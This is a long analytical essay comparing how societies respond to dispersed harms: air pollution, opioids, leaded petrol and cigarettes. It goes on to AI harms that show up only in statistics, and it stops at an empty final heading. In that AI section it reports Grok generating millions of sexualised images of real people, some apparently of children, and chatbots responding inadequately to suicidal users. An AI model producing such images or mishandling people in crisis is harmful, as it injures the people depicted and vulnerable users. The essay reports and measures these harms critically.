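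Estimates of the benefits of cutting fine particles range from $18.8 billion to $167.4 billion a year, according to an interview by Feldscher for Harvard's public health school. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the annual cost of $7.3 billion. Leaving the benefits blank in practice treats them as zero, which is outside that range. The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, told Newsday that using zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

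The change matters less for the 9-microgram limit than for other rules, because the EPA must base national air quality limits on health and may not consider costs. It can consider costs when it sets standards for power plants and cars. Outside analysts still estimate the dollar value of health benefits, but the EPA doesn't have to use their estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the health benefits lost by repealing vehicle and power plant standards at about $780 billion.

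### From pills to heroin to fentanyl

The opioid epidemic began with a legal product, OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma started selling in 1996. It was a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, and Purdue promoted it for common long-term complaints such as back pain. The FDA had approved a label stating that slow absorption was believed to make the drug less attractive to abuse, but crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once.

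Promoters of opioids often reassured doctors by citing a five-sentence letter, published in a medical journal in 1980, that reported only four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received narcotics. The addiction rate among those patients was a poor guide to the risk for people who would take the pills at home for years. Annual sales of OxyContin grew from $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000.

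National death certificate data show three overlapping waves:

| Year | All drug overdoses | Common prescription opioids | Heroin | Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 16,800 | 2,700 | 2,000 | 700 |
| 2010 | 38,300 | 10,900 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2013 | 44,000 | 11,300 | 8,300 | 3,100 |
| 2017 | 70,200 | 14,500 | 15,500 | 28,500 |
| 2022 | 107,900 | 11,900 | 5,900 | 73,800 |

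One death can appear in several columns because many people die with more than one drug in their blood. The first column also includes deaths from drugs such as cocaine and methamphetamine.

The switch to heroin was partly an unintended result of making pills safer. In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush. Heroin deaths had been rising slowly, but they nearly tripled in the next three years. Mexican heroin was also becoming cheaper and easier to find, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new tablets caused the increase. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula compared states and found that heroin deaths rose more after 2010 where more people had misused OxyContin before the change. They attributed up to 80 percent of the increase to the new tablets. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that the change did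 not reduce total deaths from heroin and other opioids, because extra heroin deaths cancelled out the deaths it prevented.

Those studies cover only the first few years. Harder-to-crush pills may have kept some people from becoming addicted, and that benefit would take longer to appear. The studies are much better evidence that restricting a supply harms people who are already dependent if nobody offers them treatment at the same time.

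Fentanyl spread for a different reason. It is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin, so smugglers can move the same number of doses in a far smaller package. Dealers began mixing it into heroin or pressing it into fake pills, and many of the people who died didn't know they were taking it. *Causes of the recent rise and decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) describes another change of source, in which manufacturing moved to Mexico when China banned fentanyl production.

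### Who saw it first

The first people to notice saw many cases in one place. In early 2000 Jay McCloskey, the federal prosecutor in Maine, wrote to warn the state's doctors about OxyContin abuse. Meanwhile Art Van Zee, a doctor in a coal-mining county in Virginia, was watching patients and their children become addicted. He complained to Purdue and petitioned for a recall. Neither man had national figures, so the company could still present these as local problems of drug abuse.

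Washington State had better evidence because its workers' compensation system recorded both prescriptions and deaths for the same people. Its medical director, Gary Franklin, noticed that workers who had come in with injuries such as back strain were dying of overdoses. In 2005 he and his colleagues reported 32 deaths through 2002 that definitely or probably came from accidental overdoses of prescribed opioids. The next year Leonard Paulozzi and others at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that the number of death certificates nationwide that mentioned opioid painkillers had risen 91 percent between 1999 and 2002. The most recent deaths in that analysis were about four years old when it was published.

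The Drug Enforcement Administration could have detected part of the opioid problem sooner. Manufacturers and distributors had to report their shipments of these drugs to the agency, whose database recorded about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012. The public learned this only in 2019, after newspapers went to court for the data. As with the near-collisions over the Potomac, the government collected the warning signs but made little use of them.

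### Prescribing rules and settlements

Washington State issued opioid dosing guidance in 2007. The same year, a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risks. The company and three executives paid about $635 million, but OxyContin sales continued. The CDC did not publish national prescribing guidelines until March 2016, twenty years after OxyContin's launch and ten years after Paulozzi's paper. More than 400,000 Americans died of overdoses of all kinds from 2006 to 2015.

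The guidelines were voluntary, but some states, insurers and pharmacies turned the suggested doses into hard limits. Some doctors then cut off long-term patients abruptly, which can lead to overdose or suicide. The CDC warned against this and replaced the guidelines with more flexible ones in 2022.

Thousands of cities, counties and states sued the opioid companies, but it was hard to attribute individual deaths to them. If a man started on prescribed pills in 2003, moved to heroin in 2011 and died with fentanyl in his blood in 2017, the manufacturer could blame the doctor, the doctor could blame the drug's label, and both could blame the dealer. Governments mostly avoided arguing over individual deaths by suing for the total cost to the public, often under public nuisance law. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance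 law didn't cover the sale of a legal product.

Most companies settled anyway. Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors finalised a $26 billion agreement in 2022. The Supreme Court rejected Purdue's first settlement in 2024 because it protected the Sackler family, the company's owners, from lawsuits without the consent of everyone who might sue. A bankruptcy judge approved a new one, worth about $7.4 billion, in November 2025. Settlements across the industry total more than $50 billion. The CDC counts about 806,000 opioid deaths from 1999 to 2023, so the settlements come to just over $60,000 per death. Most of the money goes to governments for treatment and prevention rather than to families.

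### Why deaths fell after 2023

Overdose deaths have dropped quickly. CDC (2026) estimates 67,798 in the year to March 2026, down 12.3 percent from the year before and about 39 percent from roughly 111,000 three years earlier. Dasgupta puts the peak at 112,418 in the year to August 2023 and notes that about a quarter of a million people have died since then.

Dasgupta groups the explanations under drug supply, changes in people's behaviour, and interventions such as treatment. The case for supply is that street fentanyl got weaker. Powder that the Drug Enforcement Administration tested was about 20 percent pure in 2023 and 11 percent in 2024. Deaths also fell in Canada in 2024, despite its different health policies. As for behaviour, users may be smoking fentanyl more and injecting it less, and fewer young people may be starting. Interventions include wider access to treatment and to naloxone,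 a drug that reverses overdoses and has been sold without a prescription in the United States since 2023. Fentanyl may also have already killed many of the people most likely to overdose.

The timing of the decline counts against any explanation that relies on one event in 2023. By Dasgupta's count, overdose death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in 20 more before the middle of 2023. A sudden nationwide shortage of fentanyl in 2023 could have made the decline steeper, but it couldn't have started it in most of those states.

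The pandemic may explain some of the unevenness. Dasgupta cites an estimate that up to 49 percent of the increase in overdose deaths in 2020 was due to Covid-19 and the related restrictions. If so, some of the later fall was a return to normal. Homicides also rose during the pandemic, and they are now on track to be 46 percent below their 2022 peak. Naloxone can't have caused the fall in homicides, so the two declines may share another cause, or their timing may be a coincidence.

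Local figures don't show why deaths fell either. In the same twelve months, overdose deaths fell in 842 counties and rose in 430 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. overdose deaths drop 12%, per CDC estimates*). Deaths rose in several counties in Arizona, which switched from fake pills to fentanyl powder later than other states, and this would fit a supply explanation. For nearly half of all counties, nobody outside the government can tell whether deaths rose or fell, because the CDC withholds counts between one and nine to protect privacy. The CDC lists naloxone, treatment and changes in the drug supply as possible causes, but has not estimated how much each contributed.

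### What the two harms have in common

In both cases the evidence came late, partly because deaths take a long time to count. The Six Cities team had to follow people for at least 14 years before publishing, and the CDC's first national paper on painkillers described deaths from several years earlier. Both harms also came from profitable products, and the companies selling them had good reason to dispute the evidence. But London's smoke came partly from household fires, so resistance can also come from ordinary people who would have to pay for the alternative.

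Industry questioned whether the particles in air pollution had killed anyone. Everyone agreed that opioids had killed the victims, but the companies argued about who was responsible.

Governments responded more slowly to opioids than to fine particles, even though opioid victims could be identified. Parents brought photographs of their dead children to hearings and courtrooms, while nobody could name a single person killed by fine particles. Yet the EPA set a binding limit on particles less than four years after the Six Cities paper, and the CDC took ten years after its own researchers' paper to issue voluntary advice on opioids. Stigma probably explains part of the difference, since Purdue could blame the people who misused its pills. The law probably explains more, because it required the EPA to keep reviewing the evidence on air pollution and to revise its limits, while no agency had a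 comparable duty to keep checking how many people a painkiller was killing once it was on the market.

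## What it means for a society to tolerate a harm

People often say that Americans tolerate road deaths, or that the country tolerated OxyContin. "Tolerate" suggests that somebody considered the deaths and decided to accept them, which may never have happened. People use the word for at least four different situations.

| Meaning of "tolerate" | What is going on | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
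| Ignorance | People don't know the toll | Publish a credible count. Stricter rules should follow soon after |
| Acceptance | People know the toll and think the benefit is worth it | Make prevention cheaper. People should then want more of it |
| Defeat | People know the toll and object, but organised interests outweigh them | Ask people what they want. Rules should change once the organised interest weakens or switches sides |
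| Habituation | People have grown used to the toll | Compare reactions when the harm was new. The same toll should have caused more anger then |

Congress didn't regulate car design until 1966, although Americans already knew that tens of thousands of people died on the roads every year, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. Habituation is a better explanation, because the public was furious about road deaths in 1923 and much calmer in the 1950s, when about twice as many people died. But carmakers also resisted safety rules, so the delay was partly a defeat for people who wanted those rules.

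Ignorance explains the earlier lack of a limit on fine particles, since the EPA set one less than four years after the Six Cities study. It explains only the early years of the opioid crisis, because a national count existed by 2006 and strict rules still didn't follow. Purdue's power to blame its customers looks more like defeat.

### The price of a small risk

Governments sometimes decide openly how much risk to accept. American agencies use the **value of a statistical life**, the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death.

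Much of the evidence comes from wages. In an example from The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, workers who face an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of dying each year earn about $61 more. Among 100,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive $6.1 million in extra pay. That total is called the value of a statistical life, but it doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that amount.

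The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as the base year. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has increased because prices and incomes have risen. The warning device for airliners described earlier costs $300 million and prevents one collision that would kill 60 people. Those 60 lives are worth $852 million by this method, so the device is worth buying. Brakes that cost $1.5 billion and save 100 people are not quite worth buying, because 100 lives are worth $1.42 billion.

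The method gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together, which means setting α to 1 in the N^α formula. Linnerooth-Bayer asks in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* whether officials overreact to conspicuous disasters and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. An agency that applied the same value to every death would avoid both mistakes, provided it could count the dispersed deaths.

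But the wage evidence is reliable only if workers know their risks and could have taken a safer job. A roofer who underestimates the danger or has no other offer may accept $61 for a risk he would otherwise have charged much more to take.

Agencies also apply the method inconsistently. The transport department values preventing a road death at $14.2 million, but the EPA no longer assigns a dollar value to preventing a death from soot.

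### The British bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, starts from limits on risk. These go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose leader, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on "tolerable" levels of risk from nuclear power. HSE noted that the word was new to discussions of industrial risk, and defined tolerating a risk as living with it to secure some benefit, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. This is close to acceptance in the table above, but it requires that confidence.

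The resulting system has three bands, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond nuclear power in 2001.

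The top band starts at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The bottom band starts at 1 in a million for both. In 2024, 39,254 of about 340 million Americans died on the roads, or 1 in 8,700. A British factory that exposed its neighbours to that much risk would exceed the 1 in 10,000 limit, though HSE doesn't regulate roads and most drivers choose to drive.

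HSE also has a separate limit for disasters. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of one death a century. If a plant's fumes gave each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, an average of one would die each year. That is a hundred times as many deaths, but the risk only just reaches HSE's limit for individuals. HSE would still expect the plant to reduce both risks where practicable. But its fixed limits are far stricter for deaths that come together, so regulators' criteria, as well as public emotion, distinguish between the two patterns.

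### Do present risks show what people accept?

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had already found acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial and error, so he could infer them from accident statistics. He compared the death rates of several activities with estimates of their benefits in dollars. People seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

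In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reran the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. In their best fit for voluntary activities, acceptable risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit made only about 3.5 times the risk acceptable. For involuntary activities it rose with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit made about 64 times the risk acceptable. The two lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them. The involuntary line also rested on three data points after Otway and Cohen dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. They still thought that choice and control mattered to people, but they didn't think Starr's data could show how much.

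People have not necessarily consented to the risks they live with. A driver in 1950 couldn't buy a car with an airbag, even if he wanted one. Death rates reflect what people knew, what companies sold and what legislators allowed, as well as what people wanted.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. In their 1978 study *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged whether each of 30 activities and technologies was too risky, acceptable, or safer than it needed to be. "Too risky" meant that it needed serious action, such as legislation. They chose "too risky" in half of their judgments and "acceptable" in only 40 percent.

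Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, concluded that people weren't satisfied with how markets and regulators had balanced risks and benefits. Across the 30 activities in their data, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced (a correlation of 0.81). The surveys did support one of Starr's claims, that people tolerate more risk from things they find very useful.

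*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a repeat of the survey, conducted online in 2013, in which people were more content with the risks. They judged that an activity should be safer in only 25.8 percent of cases, and that its risk was acceptable in 66.4 percent. Some of the activities had become safer, and the new sample was more varied than the original civic group in Oregon, so it is hard to say how much attitudes had changed.

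Cars were an exception. People who had first rated the risks said that motor vehicles would have to be 7.9 times safer to be acceptable, and those who had first rated the benefits said 4.7 times. By those standards, an acceptable toll in 2011 would have been about 4,100 or 6,900 deaths instead of 32,479. These numbers are rough, since only 75 people took part and the first group also wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but mountain climbing only 2.3 times. The averages may also hide disagreement. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average people wanted almost no change, which might mean that most were content or that opposite views cancelled out.

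Survey respondents could ask for safer cars without having to pay for them, although the instructions reminded them that safety has a price. Ford's customers in 1956 seemed reluctant to pay for safety. The surveys don't measure how much people would give up for fewer road deaths, but they do show that we can't take the current number of deaths as proof of consent.

### Why scattered victims rarely organise

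Many people can want a risk reduced and still not get their way. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million each and give 50 million people cleaner air worth $10 each. The benefits would total $500 million and the costs $100 million. Each company has good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting the rule. But few people would spend a day campaigning for $10, especially since they will get the cleaner air anyway if others do the work.

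The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), arguing that rules with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits pass only when someone campaigns on behalf of people who haven't organised. He called this entrepreneurial politics, and Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety was one of his examples. Such a campaigner usually needs a scandal or a crisis to get attention. Nader got attention when it emerged that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him.

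For harms that kill, the average benefit per person obscures how much a rule matters to the few people it would save. Those people don't know they are the ones it would save, and often their families never find out.

An air crash, by contrast, creates a small group of families who have lost a great deal and can find each other through the passenger list. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 and killed 50 people, the victims' families lobbied Congress for stricter pilot training, and Congress passed a law the next year. Such organizing explains the faster response to disasters, even if voters don't care more about deaths that happen together.

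Families of scattered victims do sometimes organise, however. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Its members' children had died in separate crashes, but each family knew what to blame. In 1984 Congress pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21. Knowing what caused the deaths may therefore matter more than whether the victims died together.

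### Leaded petrol

Premise 2 is that governments regulate dispersed harm late and weakly. They regulated leaded petrol late, but not weakly. American filling stations began selling it in 1923 because a lead additive stopped engines from knocking. The lead came out of exhaust pipes and got into nearly everyone's blood. It lowered children's intelligence, but no doctor could show that petrol had harmed a particular child.

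The additive also caused a sudden disaster early on, in October 1924, when five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after making it and dozens more fell ill. New York City banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales. But a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The deaths had identified victims, a known cause and heavy press coverage, and they kept leaded petrol off the market for about a year.

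Measurements had a larger effect. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The EPA set its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, using its power under the Clean Air Act to control fuel additives. The industry sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm.

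The clearest evidence came after those first limits. A national health survey found that Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. Because the whole population's level had fallen along with the use of lead in petrol, nobody had to trace the sources of each person's exposure. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits but tightened them instead. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by 91 percent by the start of 1986. Its economists had estimated the benefits at several times the cost, using the same kind of calculation that the agency has now dropped for fine particles. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

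It also helped that a powerful industry had turned against leaded petrol. To meet new pollution limits, carmakers fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters. Lead destroys these converters, so General Motors, which had helped to create the lead additive, now needed unleaded petrol. Refiners had to supply that fuel for new cars anyway, so removing the remaining lead became cheaper every year.

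### Cigarettes

Tobacco companies had no such reason to change sides, and they had a scientific question to exploit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that statistics on car accidents are easy to obtain, while measuring the risks of tobacco takes complex studies. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in British hospitals with 649 similar patients who didn't have it. Only two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. An American study also linked smoking to lung cancer that year.

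The companies spent the next decade insisting that the matter was unsettled. In 1964 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and that the average male smoker's risk was nine to ten times a non-smoker's. That ratio is much harder to explain away than the 1.26 of the Six Cities study. Congress required warnings on packets from 1966, but the same law stopped the states from requiring stronger ones. Cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in January 1971.

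Two later changes weakened the industry. Research on second-hand smoke showed that smokers were endangering people who hadn't chosen the risk, and many places banned smoking in offices, planes and restaurants. This fits Starr's broad claim about choice, since people near smokers got protection that smokers didn't. The states also sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. A state with its own lawyers and a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars is much harder to fight than one patient, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

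| | Leaded petrol in the US | Cigarettes in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Strong statistical evidence of harm | About 1979 to 1983 | 1950 |
| First national rule | 1973 | 1966 |
| Strictest national rule | Ban for road vehicles in 1996 | FDA control over the product from 2009 |

Smoking fell from 34 percent of Americans in 1978 to 19 percent in 2011, according to figures cited by Fox-Glassman and Weber. Few public health campaigns have achieved more. But cigarettes are still legal, and the rules on them still look weak for a product that kills about 480,000 Americans a year, according to a long-standing CDC estimate. That is about twelve times as many as die on the roads.

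Leaded petrol and cigarettes both support the claim that rules on dispersed harm come late. Leaded petrol shows that the rules can still be strong, even when nobody can name a victim. The main difference was how hard each product was to give up. Drivers could switch to unleaded petrol and hardly notice, but smokers were addicted and had no easy substitute, and the cigarette companies would have lost their whole business.

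## AI harms that show up only in statistics

Leaded petrol left lead in nearly everyone's blood, where a national health survey could measure it. AI leaves no such trace in the people it harms, so the best figures on its dispersed harms come from company records, complaint forms, surveys and employment trends. With most of these figures, it is hard to tell how much of the harm AI caused.

### Chatbots and people in distress

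Each week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Dataconomy (2025) put this group at over a million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

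These are counts of people in distress, whether or not a chatbot harmed them. About 5 percent of American adults say they seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so any service with 800 million users, even a telephone company, will have many who are suicidal.

The counts are also rough. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide. A system that catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent of users. Nearly half of those flags are false alarms, and the system still misses 200 people who are planning suicide.

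To estimate harm from the number of distressed users, we'd need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. OpenAI says that an update in October 2025 cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it doesn't give the original rate. On test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong, the new model responded as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. Because those conversations were unusually hard, the remaining 9 percent can't simply be multiplied by a million users. Even the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

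The newer reporting is more about safeguards than about outcomes. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes how alerts meant for families failed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the volume of disturbing messages.

There is also evidence of benefit. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, researchers at Dartmouth gave some of them a therapy chatbot called Therabot and made the rest wait. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by about half on average among those who used it, much more than in the waiting group. But the researchers had trained Therabot for therapy and were monitoring the conversations, so the result doesn't carry over to ChatGPT. In an earlier survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3 percent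 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Those students had chosen to use Replika, and the survey had no comparison group.

Even with the full transcript, we can't always tell how a chatbot affected someone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Her mother has written that the chatbot urged Sophie to get professional help. We can't know whether it kept her going for a while or took the place of a person who would have raised the alarm.

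### Could anyone detect 900 deaths?

If a billion people use chatbots and 9 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year, which is close to the world average, that is 90,000 deaths a year. If chatbots raised or lowered that rate by 1 percent, the difference would be 900 deaths a year, about thirteen times the number killed in the Potomac collision.

Chance alone wouldn't hide a change of 900 deaths, because the typical random swing in a count of 90,000 is its square root, 300. But suicide rates also move for other reasons, such as recessions and changes in drug use. The number of suicides in the United States rose by almost 5 percent from 2020 to 2021 and by nearly 3 percent the year after. A 3 percent change among the billion users would be 2,700 deaths, enough to hide an effect of 900. Death certificates also don't record whether someone used a chatbot, so nobody has an actual count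 of suicides among users.

In a randomised trial, other causes would affect both groups equally. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in something this rare, the trial would need to follow about 1.7 billion people in each group for a year. Detecting a 10 percent change would take about 18 million per group. Nobody could keep 18 million people away from chatbots. A company could test two versions of its safeguards on groups of that size, but it would need a lawful way to find out who later died, and it would have to stop if one version looked clearly worse.

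The calculation so far assumes that chatbots affect everyone slightly. They might instead do great harm to a few people:

| Who is affected | Usual deaths per year | Extra deaths | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 billion users, risk up 1 percent | 90,000 | 900 | 300 |
| 10 million heavy users, risk doubled | 900 | 900 | 30 |

The toll is the same in both rows, but researchers would be very unlikely to miss it in the second if they knew who the heavy users were. (The table assumes heavy users start with an average risk, but theirs is probably higher.) A flat total isn't reassuring, because chatbots could be killing 900 heavy users a year while saving 900 other people.

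The most promising studies would look at particular groups. One option is to use Doll and Hill's method for studying smoking and compare the chat records of people who died by suicide with those of similar people who didn't. This would be cheap, but heavy chatbot use among those who died wouldn't prove much, because despair may well have led them to the chatbot. Doll and Hill didn't have this problem, since lung cancer doesn't lead people to take up smoking.

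A better method is to study changes in access that are unrelated to users' state of mind. Facebook opened to American colleges at different dates, so economists could compare students who had it with students who didn't yet. They found that mental health got worse after it arrived. Researchers may be able to do something similar with Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. It stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, so 17-year-olds could be compared with 18-year-olds before and after the change. Emergency visits for self-harm would be a better measure than deaths because they are far more common. Even then, researchers would only find an effect much larger than 1 percent.

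### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 lists about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. These made up roughly 2 percent of the approximately one million complaints the FBI received and 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion in total losses.

Those shares could be far too low. Victims mention AI in a complaint only if they noticed it, and they can miss a good voice clone or be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a fluent email. Many victims never complain. The shares could also overstate the losses AI caused, because the same criminals might have got the same money with an ordinary phone call. To estimate the true effect, researchers would need to know how often scams succeed with and without AI, but scammers have the best records of that.

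Harm from sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, is much easier to attribute, because the image itself is the harm and the software that made it is often known. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days around New Year 2026. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

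Three million images over 11 days is about 11,000 an hour, well above the peak of 6,700 that Gomez and colleagues give for the same episode, so the two counts must cover different things. The campaign group included people in underwear or swimwear and didn't establish how many had agreed to the picture, so 3 million is a poor estimate of the number of victims, though most people would count any of the 23,000 as a serious harm.

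Surveys count victims more directly. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, the figure was 1 child in 25. Children can only report images they know about, so the real number may be higher.

Governments reacted to Grok within days. By mid-January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, and X had restricted editing pictures of real people. Apps that remove clothes from photographs had existed for years without causing a similar reaction. Unlike the images from those apps, Grok's appeared in public, on one platform and within a few days of each other, so millions of small harms looked a lot like a sudden disaster.

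### Jobs missing from a trend line

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take these figures from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two labor research groups. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

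Excess deaths are counted the same way, and both estimates depend heavily on what would have happened otherwise. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before, even without AI, the expected figure after seven years falls to about 32.3 million, and the estimate of missing jobs shrinks by three-quarters.

The report itself says that AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates made companies more cautious about hiring, and many had hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing also weakens the case for AI as the cause, because ChatGPT was less than five months old at the start of April 2023, and few companies could have reorganised their offices around it by then.

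Payroll records provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations was stable.

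The 16 percent figure controls for shocks that hit a whole firm. If high interest rates force a bank to cut back, its young programmers and young security guards should both suffer, and comparing the two groups removes the shared effect. The result also held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, which had done much of the hiring during the pandemic. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it. Something other than AI could still have hit only young people in jobs exposed to AI, but such a cause is harder to think of than high interest rates.

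The 16 percent is a relative decline in one age group and one set of occupations, so it can't be applied to all young workers or added to the 1.5 million. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, or SIEPR, concludes that AI could be creating pockets of disruption that are hard to see in national data. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points, and SIEPR thinks AI may be part of the reason.

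Of the harms here, this one has the least visible victims. The missing workers "aren't being laid off", according to the report on missing jobs. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing can't tell whether a company gave the work to an AI system, somebody else or nobody. She also has no employer to sue or former colleagues to organise with.

### Robotaxis and the lives nobody notices

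With driverless cars the statistics point the other way. Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
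| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |

In the first row, that comes to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's evaluation of its own product deserves suspicion, but outsiders can check it. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, it publishes the data behind its comparison, and its method has been peer-reviewed. The human injury figure is adjusted for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would presumably be closer to Waymo's record.

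The data can't yet show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.8 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 6 percent of the time by chance. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for this comparison.

The results also apply only to the places where the cars have driven. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

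If the figures are right, several dozen people have avoided a serious crash because a computer was driving, and none of them knows it. But anyone a robotaxi injures can be identified and can sue, with video from several cameras as evidence.

### When the victim has a name

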